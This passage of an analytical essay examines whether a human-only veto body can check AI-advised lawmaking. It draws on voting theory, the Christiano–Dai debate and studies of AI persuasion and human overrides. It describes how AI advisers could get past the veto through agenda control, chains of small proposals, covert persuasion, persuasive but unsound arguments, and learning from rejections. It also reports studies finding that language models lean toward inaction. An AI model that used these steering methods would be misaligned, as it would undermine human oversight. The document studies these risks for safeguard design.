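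Tsebelis gives the example of the Council of Ministers, the main lawmaking body of what became the European Union, where governments normally decided unanimously. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. But the governments that gave up their vetoes presumably wanted the market too, so the new voting rule may not have been the only cause.

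The effect of a strict voting rule depends on how closely the members agree. If all nine had ideal points between 4 and 6, even a unanimity rule would block nothing that the legislature would accept. Cohesion therefore makes change easier under a strict rule, but Tsebelis notes that it tends to make change harder under simple majority rule, because a cohesive body has a small yolk and fewer unexpected coalitions can form.

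A simple majority rule can also be stricter than it looks. Tsebelis points out that if some parties vote against everything, the others need more than a simple majority among themselves. Suppose the members at 7, 8 and 9 want strong protection for digital minds but refuse on principle to approve anything that AI advisers contributed to. Approval then needs five of the other six votes, the member at 1 becomes decisive, and the body will accept nothing beyond 2. Abstentions have the same effect if the rule requires a majority of all members. If a quarter of them abstain, a change needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and many members might abstain on hard moral questions.

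A two-thirds rule for blocking has the opposite effect. If six of the nine had to oppose a change to stop it, four supporters would be enough to prevent a block, and the body would let through anything up to 12. The founders of an unassisted body would need to specify which rule they mean, because "a two-thirds vote" could describe a strong veto or one that the other players absorb completely.

### Can the members stay independent?

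AI can influence people's opinions even if they vote without its help. The members would read news that AI had helped to write and talk to friends who consulted AI advisers. Some would have learned their ethics from an AI tutor. If these influences moved a body's position from 1 to 5, the other players would absorb its veto, even though the members still voted unassisted and nobody had broken a rule.

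Hamilton thought bad motives were much less likely to infect every part of a government at once than to infect each part in turn. This is a good reason to have several bodies if different things influence them, but a weaker one if the same few AI systems inform the council, the legislature and the families of the unassisted members.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a more thorough separation, between deliberation and competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what people want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition favours whatever ideas spread best, and Christiano fears that as AI speeds it up, people will end up with values they would not have chosen on reflection.

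Stopping competition would be very hard, so Christiano suggests that people let AI systems compete on their behalf. The systems would earn money and keep their owners safe while the owners deliberated at a human pace. Once people knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the influence the systems had gained. An unassisted body would need similar protection, although Christiano was not proposing a veto and his deliberators rely on AI to protect them.

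He acknowledges that persuasion fits badly into this scheme, because people both learn from and manipulate one another by talking. They could deliberate apart for a long time, which would also stop them learning from each other, or they could agree not to manipulate. In the discussion that followed, Dai pointed out that such an agreement needs a definition of manipulation, and that almost nobody was working on one. Dai later suggested in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against AI persuasion may depend on solving metaphilosophy, that is, working out what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well, and that this could take decades.

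Dai's main objection was that shelter might be harmful. Human deliberation may have come this far only because of competition. On Dai's account, the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, habits of reasoning might drift at random. People hold some beliefs partly to signal things about themselves, much as they choose clothes, so beliefs could change as fashions do. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value.

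Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check and found the prospect of losing it "scary". But he saw little evidence for widespread, permanent backsliding, and he guessed the loss at about 20 per cent. Half of the loss would come from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and competition might prevent about half of those mistakes. The other half of the loss would come from harder mistakes, most of which competition would not prevent. For the avoidable mistakes, he worried less about poor reasoning itself than about people locking in a bad view before they had time to recover from it, so he favoured limits on some kinds of binding commitments.

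Dai replied that reasoning in public life was already getting worse, and asked what would make people snap out of bad ideas. Neither of them based the percentages on a model, so the figures mainly show how much they disagreed. Dai also argued that even if people later shut themselves off from new technology, they would keep whatever damage it had already done to their habits of thought. An unassisted body founded after AI advisers had become common would therefore start with members whose thinking those advisers had helped shape.

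More isolation might protect the members from steering, but it would also leave them less informed and more exposed to drift. They would probably refuse more, and outsiders would have even less idea why. Christiano himself worries that sheltered deliberation would let people with bad reasoning habits keep their influence, because nothing they controlled would depend on how well they reasoned. A veto works this way by design, since its holders keep it whether or not they use it wisely. Outside critics could put some pressure on the members to reason well, but in a society that relied on AI, most of those critics would have AI advisers.

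## Could AI advisers steer people past a veto?

The members of an unassisted body could end up with a law they would never have chosen, even if nobody influenced them. A veto lets them refuse a proposal, but somebody else decides what to propose. In the digital minds example, the council, which works with AI advisers, makes that decision.

### The power to propose

The agenda setter is the player who chooses which proposal the others must accept or reject. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyzed what happens when only one player can make proposals. Their typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure to local voters. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law. Most voters might prefer something in between, but nobody else can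 propose it. The superintendent therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

The council can also steer the outcome by choosing what to propose. Suppose the law is at 0, and the ideal positions are 6 for the council, 4 for the legislature and 1 for the unassisted body. The body will accept anything between 0 and 2, so the council proposes 1.9. That is 0.9 from the body's ideal, while the present law is 1 away, so the body agrees but is barely better off. If the body had made the proposal, it would have chosen 1, and the other two would have agreed because both prefer 1 to 0. The veto lets the body block any law it thinks worse than the present one, but the proposer chooses among the laws that everyone would accept.

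Tsebelis reaches the same result for two veto players in a two-dimensional policy space. Whichever of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets its favourite among the policies that the other will accept. He concludes that American presidents have less power over legislation than their title suggests, because Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. A body of people working without AI help would be in the same position if AI advisers wrote the proposals and it could only accept or reject them.

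Romer and Rosenthal found that the agenda setter gains more when the fallback is worse. If the law on digital minds were at −3, the body, which wants 1, would accept anything below 5, so the council could get nearly 5. The same could happen without any change to the text of the law if owners found new and crueller uses for digital minds, until the members thought that doing nothing was as bad as a law at −3. The council might therefore do best to wait while things got worse. A body desperate for change will not obstruct the correction of a terrible wrong, but it may have to accept much more than it wants.

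A weaker veto can even leave its holder better off. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters may gain if the superintendent can levy some tax without asking them, because the fallback is then less dire and the superintendent has less leverage over them. Likewise, if the council could raise the law to 0.5 on its own, the body would refuse anything above 1.5, which it prefers to 1.9.

The fallback can also be arbitrary. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model in Oregon, where a school district that lost a budget vote could still levy an amount calculated from its spending in 1916. Likewise, the laws that happened to be in force at the start of a long reflection could shape every later bargain.

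The model assumes that the agenda setter knows exactly what the voters will accept. A human council would have to guess whether the body's limit was 2 or 1.5, and might leave a margin for error. AI advisers that had studied the members' votes and writings could probably guess better and let the council go closer to the limit. The advisers may also be the real agenda setters if the council considers only the options they present.

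### Leaving the judgement to people

In *AIMED* (2025), the philosopher Luca Rivelli proposes a form of AI-assisted ethics that comes close to a human-only veto. He borrows a distinction from Hans Reichenbach's philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is sound. Rivelli would allow AI only in discovery.

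The procedure starts with a computer analysis of existing writing on the problem, to identify ambiguities and conflicts of values. A small group of experts then chooses a guiding moral principle. A language model helps them turn it into several competing policies, each written as explicit steps that people can check. A separate committee then deliberates without the model. It can accept, amend or reject the policies, and it must record its reasons. If an adopted policy turns out badly, the people responsible must revise or revoke it.

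Rivelli defends this division by arguing that only a person can endorse a moral claim and answer for it. On this view, an argument from a language model becomes a reason when somebody examines and adopts it. From this we can tell who is accountable for a decision, but not who influenced it. A committee could take full responsibility for choosing 1.9 and write an honest defence of it without ever having considered 1.

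Rivelli addresses the worry that people trust automated systems too readily and that the committee would become a rubber stamp. Members receive several options, so they have to compare them and cannot simply approve one. They can also send them all back and ask for more. Reasoning set out in explicit steps is easier to fault than eloquent prose, and members who must write their own justification cannot just cite the model.

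The power to amend would probably limit agenda setting more than any of these. A body that could change 1.9 to 1 would no longer face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Several options help less if they all come from the same source, since a body choosing among 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 would still end up at 1.7. Competition between advisers would help more. If another adviser wanted as little protection as possible and could also make proposals, each would have to offer something the body liked better than the other's offer, and the offers would converge on 1. But this requires advisers with different aims, and the aims of several copies of one AI system might not differ.

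To amend a proposal, members must also be able to think of the missing option. This is easy when the options are points on a line, because anyone who dislikes 1.9 can suggest 1. It is harder with real moral proposals. The best arrangement for digital minds, for example, might be a legal status that nobody has yet imagined. If people leave discovery to AI, they will depend on AI for such ideas.

### A series of small steps

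Advisers who could not get one large change past the body might try many small ones. This fails against a single veto player with fixed preferences, who accepts a change only if it brings the law closer to the player's ideal. If the body's ideal is 1 and the law starts at 0, no series of accepted changes can take the law to 2 or beyond. Once the body has accepted 1.9, it will accept only laws between 0.1 and 1.9. If laws vary along two dimensions, a series of proposals can move the law from one side of the ideal to the other, but each accepted change must still bring it closer to the ideal.

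A body that votes by majority on two or more questions is easier to steer to a bad outcome. Suppose the three members with ideals at (3,2), (7,2) and (3,5) are again voting on the protection of digital minds and of farmed animals, and the law is already at (4,3), the centre of their yolk. An agenda setter makes three proposals in turn, and each member votes for whichever law is closer to their ideal.

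| Law before the vote | Proposal | Members in favour | Distance of the proposal from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,3) | (2.2,3) | (3,2) and (3,5) | 1.8 |
| (2.2,3) | (4.5,6) | (7,2) and (3,5) | 3.0 |
| (4.5,6) | (5,−1) | (3,2) and (7,2) | 4.1 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three members like the final law less than the one they started with. Each of them wanted farmed animals to have a protection level of at least 2, but the final law sets it at −1.

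The size of the yolk limits how fast this can happen. A single accepted step can add at most 2*r* to the law's distance from the centre, where *r* is the yolk's radius. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) applies this limit repeatedly to show that a law starting at distance *d* from the centre can be at most *d* + 2*kr* away after *k* steps. The yolk in the example has a radius of 1, so three steps could have added at most 6, and they added 4.1.

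If a group decides two or more questions by majority vote, however, a long enough series of votes can almost always lead from any policy to any other, no matter how extreme. The exception is the rare case in which one policy can beat or tie with every alternative. This result is called the McKelvey–Schofield theorem. Richard McKelvey proved it in 1976 for preferences that depend on distance, and Norman Schofield extended it in 1978 to a much wider range of preferences.

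Feld and colleagues explain why with geometry. Wherever the law is, it and the yolk's centre lie on the same side of some median line (a line that splits the membership about evenly). A majority will accept a move to almost the law's mirror image across that line, and that image is further from the centre. An agenda setter can keep making such moves until the law is further from the centre than the chosen destination, then bring it to the exact spot in at most two more votes.

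This is harder in practice because the agenda setter must know every member's preferences, and members must be willing to vote for tiny improvements. The route also tends to swing wildly, as when the protection of farmed animals went from 3 to 6 to −1, and somebody would probably notice. A rule against large changes would greatly slow the drift. In an example from Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no change may be larger than 6. A law 10 from the centre can then move outwards by at most about 0.6 in one vote, and a law 30 away by only 0.2.

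Looking ahead does not always protect members from being steered. If the agenda setter must publish the whole agenda before voting begins, members who look ahead will not let the law end up more than 4*r* further from the centre than it started. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models an agenda setter that makes one proposal at a time and adapts each to the result of the last vote. This agenda setter always gets its favourite outcome, regardless of where the law begins and how well voters foresee what is coming, as long as preferences meet a condition that usually holds when there are several questions. A long reflection would probably proceed one proposal at a time, because nobody could list in advance the arguments people would discover along the way.

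Other veto players limit the drift. Suppose the legislature acts like one person with an ideal at (0,3). It would accept the move from (4,3) to (2.2,3) but refuse the next move, to (4.5,6), which would end the series. A veto player with one fixed ideal keeps the law inside the circle centred on that ideal and passing through the starting point. Real legislatures also vote by majority, so they can drift too, but the agenda setter would then need every proposal in the series to pass both bodies. The risk of gradual steering is therefore a reason to want several bodies with vetoes, whether or not one of them works without AI.

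### Proposals that nobody makes

The unassisted body can veto only the proposals it receives. If the advisers persuaded the council that digital minds deserved no further thought, that body would have nothing to vote on. The law would stay at 0, and the council would look merely cautious to outsiders.

There is some evidence that language models lean towards inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested language models for it in 2025 with 13 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did.

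Lee and colleagues built a larger test with 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's approval, and the question is whether the driver should give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver should intervene. A model that prioritises ending the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no, while one that prioritises avoiding killing it should answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times has favoured inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

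The eight models they tested did this in 6 to 55 per cent of the dilemmas. In each of three model families, the larger model did it less often than the smaller one. Among the Llama models, for example, the rate fell from 49 to 11 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it said yes to both versions in 23 per cent of cases, so it was not especially consistent.

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only the cases on which AI personas representing five schools of ethics disagreed. The average rate was 30 per cent for those cases and about 12 per cent for the ones they left out. But a council engaged in moral reflection would mostly face contested questions. A better reason to doubt that these rates would apply is that the eight models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the trend within model families suggests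 that stronger advisers would be less biased. The prompt also affected the bias, which fell on average when the models had to state a moral principle before answering and rose when they had to answer and then argue against their answer.

An adviser with omission bias would discourage the council from introducing protection for digital minds, and equally from repealing protection that already existed. A human-only veto would make this status-quo bias worse, because the unassisted body can only block changes, not start them.

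### How far can AI move people's opinions?

Nobody can lead a single veto player away from its ideal in small steps as long as that ideal stays fixed. But suppose the body accepts a law at 1.9, lives with it for twenty years, and comes to think that 3 would be best. It would then accept anything between 1.9 and 4.1. Someone could also bribe, threaten or replace the members, but persuasion is harder to detect because persuaded members would sincerely say that they had changed their minds.

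The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

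Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI moved people by about 13 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. Elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Some of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and returned to reach 9.7 points. In the remaining experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

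AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when they had been misled. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect good arguments, but part of the effect is steering. A council could protect itself by making its advisers write briefly and slowly, but it would learn less from them.

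When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot secretly tries to persuade people while they use it for other things. The 3,160 American participants used a purpose-built assistant. After four weeks of normal use, some participants' assistants spent eight weeks arguing against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group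 used a normal assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Openings to make the argument secretly were rare, and 40 per cent of the secret group never encountered it. Those who encountered it more often were no more persuaded. Participants rated the altered assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

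A council that asks its advisers about digital minds is roughly like the people in the open conversation, because the subject comes up every time. Members of an unassisted body who use AI only for recipes and travel plans are more like the people in the secret group. This comparison supports keeping a separate body, since its members would probably be much harder to steer than the council. But the comparison is rough, because the chatbot was told to be restrained, and a determined company could also have trained it to be more persuasive.

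We can't learn much from either study about moral views over decades, because the outcome depends heavily on whether small effects accumulate. If secret persuasion added 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and none of it faded, people would move about 2.2 standard deviations in ten years, enough to turn a typical opponent into a strong supporter. If it faded at the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues found, the total would level off at about 0.11. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of a growing effect in their weekly surveys, which is mildly reassuring, but eight weeks is a short time, and their subject was an economic policy that most people rarely think about. Moral convictions may be harder to shift, but people often build friendships and habits around a new one, so a change might also last longer.

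### Advice that nobody can check

Wei Dai worries that AI advisers could steer people even if nobody intends them to. MacAskill had suggested that people work on training AI systems to answer deep questions about the future, so that good answers arrive sooner. Dai replied that this could backfire, because people can measure progress in philosophy only by whether an argument seems right to them, and an AI system may find it easier to produce arguments that seem right than arguments that are right. Dai compares this with a problem that researchers often meet when they use one language model to grade another in training, where the model being trained learns to give answers that the grader rates highly, whether or not they are good.

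Dai does not say how much easier it would be, and perhaps nobody can. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people failed to notice false claims about public policy, even though anyone with time and a search engine could have checked them. A mistaken premise in an argument about the moral status of digital minds would be harder to find.

An unassisted body has this problem too. If developers trained advisers to write proposals that survived the veto, the body would become another grader, and the advisers would be rewarded for winning its approval. Rivelli's committee sends its reasons for rejecting a proposal back to the people working with the model. That feedback would help an honest adviser do better, but it would also show what the committee fails to notice. Developers could keep the body's decisions out of training, but advisers with access to public records could still learn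 from them.

Christiano is more hopeful about detecting manipulation. In a discussion with Dai, he argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one, so an equally capable AI system could warn the person who receives it. If he is right, members of a body that works without AI advisers would avoid the risk of being manipulated by them but lose the best available defence against manipulation.

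Dai doubted that such a system could tell manipulation from an honest change of mind. If it flagged anything that a person would not normally say, a new moral idea would look as suspicious as an attack, and moral progress would depend on what the filters treated as normal. Christiano preferred a system that assessed how a message would affect the listener's judgement, not whether the speaker had been compromised. Dai answered that this system could not find the errors in philosophical claims unless somebody had first worked out which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth.

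Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could repeatedly ask it the same questions and look for changes in its answers. They could check the council's advisers this way without any member of the unassisted body having to consult an AI system. The auditors could detect a shift in the advisers' answers on digital minds, but they would still need to judge whether the new arguments were better.

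## How many good changes would be lost for each bad one stopped?

An unassisted body will sometimes reject good changes and let bad ones through, however carefully its members judge. The veto is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the good it blocks.

Tsebelis's theory explains a refusal by what the veto player wants. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz treat it as a judgement that may be mistaken. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they argued that the way an organisation arranges its decision makers affects which mistakes it makes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one member's approval is enough. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also loses more good ones.

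The council, the legislature and the unassisted body together form a hierarchy, and the body is its last filter.

### The break-even point

Suppose 100 proposals reach the body, 80 good and 20 bad. The body blocks 30 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones, so it can partly tell them apart. It still blocks 24 good changes and only 12 bad ones. The veto therefore benefits society only if the average bad change does more than twice as much harm as the average good one does good.

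More generally, let *p* be the share of proposals that are good, *b* the benefit of a good change and *h* the harm of a bad one. If the body blocks a share *x* of the good proposals and a share *y* of the bad ones, its veto pays when

(1 − *p*) × *y* × *h* > *p* × *x* × *b*.

The left side is the harm avoided and the right side is the benefit lost. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive a rule for when an organisation should accept every project without review, and for a single reviewer their rule reduces to this one. If the reviewer blocks good and bad projects at the same rate (*x* = *y*), reviewing is worthwhile only if the average project does more harm than good.

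The share of good proposals depends on the earlier filters. Suppose the council starts with 200 ideas, half of them good. If the council and the legislature together approve 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones, the body receives the 80 good and 20 bad proposals in the example. If better advisers raised the approval rate for good ideas to 95 per cent and cut the rate for bad ones to 5 per cent, the body would receive 95 good proposals and 5 bad ones. If the advisers had steered the council and persuaded the legislature too, it might receive 20 good and 80 bad.

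| Proposals reaching the body | Good changes lost | Bad changes stopped | Harm-to-benefit ratio above which the veto pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 good, 20 bad | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 95 good, 5 bad | 28.5 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 20 good, 80 bad | 6 | 48 | 0.125 |

The body is equally good at telling good changes from bad ones in every row. Sah and Stiglitz write that any scrutiny is undesirable when nearly all projects are good, so a check on advisers becomes harder to justify as the advisers get better.

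But nobody can be sure which row describes the council. Suppose a bad change does twice as much harm as a good one does good, and the council is either excellent (95 good, 5 bad) or steered (20 good, 80 bad). The veto then does more good than harm if the chance that the council has been steered is above 20 per cent. This assumes that the body still catches 60 per cent of bad proposals when the advisers are trying to get them through. If it caught only 30 per cent of them, the threshold would rise to 35 per cent.

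So far the body has been a single judge. Suppose instead that it has nine members, each of whom independently rejects 30 per cent of good proposals and 60 per cent of bad ones. If 80 good proposals and 20 bad ones come before it, the number of each that it rejects depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Votes needed to approve a change | Good changes lost | Bad changes stopped | Harm-to-benefit ratio above which the veto pays |
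|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 of 9 | 21.6 | 18.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 of 9 | 64.3 | 19.9 | 3.2 |
| 9 of 9 | 76.8 | 20.0 | 3.8 |

Nine mediocre judges who vote by simple majority do much better than one, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Requiring unanimity stops almost every bad change but lets through only three or four good ones. Sah and Stiglitz prove that approval should need less than a majority if the average project is worth doing and each member is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one.

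The result depends on members making their mistakes independently. If all nine members lack the same piece of evidence about digital minds, they will probably make the same mistake, and counting their votes will not correct it. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that everyone in the organisation wants the same thing and differs only in judgement, which may not be true of the council and the unassisted body. Somebody must decide which changes are good before anyone can use the model to count how many good ones are lost.

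### When a refused proposal comes back

A council that believes in its proposal will try again. If each attempt is independent and the body still rejects 30 per cent of good proposals and 60 per cent of bad ones, a good proposal fails three times in a row with probability 0.3³, or about 3 per cent, and a bad one with probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. So about 97 per cent of good proposals and 78 per cent of bad ones pass within three attempts.

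Resubmission makes the body something like a polyarchy spread over time, since one approval is enough. With three attempts allowed, it loses about two of the original 80 good proposals and stops about four of the 20 bad ones. The veto therefore does more good than harm even if a bad change does only a little more than half as much harm as a good one does good. But it also lets through eight bad changes that a single-attempt rule would have stopped. Allowing one attempt is better than allowing three if a bad change does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a good one does good.

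In practice the attempts would not be independent. If the same members hear the same argument a year later, most of them will vote as they did before, so good proposals will gain little from a second hearing. New members or new evidence would make the second attempt closer to independent.

Bad proposals may also become more likely to pass each time they return. Suppose advisers learn from each refusal what the members object to, so that a bad proposal has a 40 per cent chance of passing on the first attempt, 60 per cent on the second and 80 per cent on the third. Then 95 per cent of bad proposals pass within three attempts, and the body hardly filters them. Requiring new evidence before a proposal can return would slow this down, but requiring only a new argument would not, because AI advisers can produce new arguments with almost no effort.

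### What happens when people overrule better-informed advice

The error rates in these examples are invented. The nearest real measurements come from employers and courts that gave people an algorithm's recommendation and let them overrule it.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers had data on about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after testing began, and counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. Managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers if they made them because they had noticed something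 the test missed.

Some managers hired a red applicant over a green or yellow one, then hired the passed-over applicant in a later month. The passed-over applicants stayed about 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red ones. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicant turned down an offer. They also warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or where people work in teams.

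Bail courts in a large American city are a closer parallel to a veto. An algorithm there recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether these overrides prevented misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges did not look unskilled merely because they released more people.

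The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better to override it by tossing a coin. These judges blocked good recommendations at about the same rate as bad ones, or at a higher rate. The remaining tenth beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of facts it did not consider, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and overreacted when a different defendant committed a serious crime on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cautions that the sample had only 62 judges, so a tenth of them is about six people.

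Radiologists make a different mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 of them to read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came largely from the same image. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI system lacked, did help them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the system's predictions.

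The pattern seems to be general. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person made the result worse by about half a standard deviation where the AI was stronger, but the combination did better than either alone where the person was stronger.

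People can also fail by deferring to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave them wrong answers. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. A veto holder who behaved this way would block a larger share of good proposals than of bad ones. These findings give some support to keeping the members of an unassisted body away from AI, although the members would still see the council's proposal and know that AI had informed it.

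Two trials in American child protection had better results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave an algorithm to workers who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 per cent lower than when workers had no algorithm. The workers also paid closer attention to complementary information that the algorithm emphasised. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals and found fewer later reports of maltreatment. People kept the final say in both trials, but neither trial tested whether the algorithm would have done better without them. Judging a veto requires that comparison, because if the unassisted body had no veto, the assisted process would go ahead on its own.

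### What the studies can tell us about moral questions

Each of these studies could count a clear outcome, either whether workers stayed or whether defendants appeared in court. Angelova and colleagues stress that their method works because bail judges have one narrow legal objective, and that it would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may have several. Decisions about the legal status of digital minds are even less like bail decisions, because people disagree about what a good outcome would be and no later event would settle the disagreement.

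The radiology experiment is the closest comparison, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five senior radiologists. A panel of philosophers could grade an unassisted body the same way, but the grade would measure only how often the body agreed with philosophers. We would learn little even from that if the philosophers had used the same AI advisers as the council.

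The override studies may also make an unassisted body look worse than it would be. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, while the members of a standing body could spend months on a proposal. More importantly, nobody designed the hiring test or the bail algorithm to mislead its users, so the studies measure how much human discretion worsens decisions when the advice is not deceptive. The main reason for a human-only veto is that the advice might be deceptive.

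The difficulty of finding good judges probably does carry over. The best and worst bail judges had similar politics and years of experience, and overrode the algorithm about equally often. The only clear difference in their backgrounds was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers could identify the better judges only because they had data on thousands of outcomes. Founders of an unassisted body would have no such data, so they could not select the skilled tenth and would probably get members closer to the average.

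They could at least test for some kinds of error by secretly mixing in proposals that rest on a known fallacy or a false statistic. The share the members caught would give a rough estimate of *y*. But this estimate would probably be too high, since the test could include only errors that people already know how to find.

### Why uncertain members vote no

An unassisted body would often be unsure, and people who are unsure tend to keep what they have. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some people saw a neutral list of options, while others learned that the money was already in one of them. People chose an option more often when it was the existing one.

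Voters can block a reform that most of them would come to like even if they have no such bias. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explain how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991), and their reasoning can be adapted to the nine-member body. Suppose that after a few years of living with a law to protect digital minds, five members would each judge it an improvement worth 3 units, and the other four would each judge it a loss of 1 unit. Four of the five who would gain already know it. The remaining five members know only that one of them will gain and four will lose. Each of these five expects (3 − 4)/5, or −0.2 units, so all five vote no and the law fails by five votes to four. If it had passed, a majority would have come to support it, and the net benefit would have been 11 units.

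If the uncertain members wrongly expected to like a law, they would pass it, discover their mistake and vote to repeal it. But they can't discover that a law they rejected would have been popular, so Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. Their argument fits a body that decides alone. Where repeal also needs the consent of a council and a legislature, a mistaken law could survive too.

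Evidence from ballots suggests that tiredness has a similar effect. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (2016), Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson compared Californian voters who met the same question at different places on the ballot because some areas had more local contests than others. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain or vote for the status quo. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that 6 per cent of the propositions they studied would have passed without this fatigue. A council with AI advisers could produce proposals far faster than unassisted people could read them, so the members might refuse many only because they were tired.

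Voting no when in doubt can still be reasonable. A member who wants the best result on average should approve a proposal if the chance that it is good is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*), where *h* is the harm a bad change does and *b* is the benefit of a good one. If the harm is twice the benefit, the threshold is two-thirds, and a member who is 60 per cent confident that the proposal is good should refuse. A member with no opinion should start from the council's record. If 80 per cent of its proposals are good, that member should approve, but on moral questions nobody knows the record.

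### The amateur and the chess champion

In the June 2026 essay on handing decisions to morally reflective AIs, Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over such systems to letting "a rank amateur" veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The argument behind the comparison runs roughly as follows:

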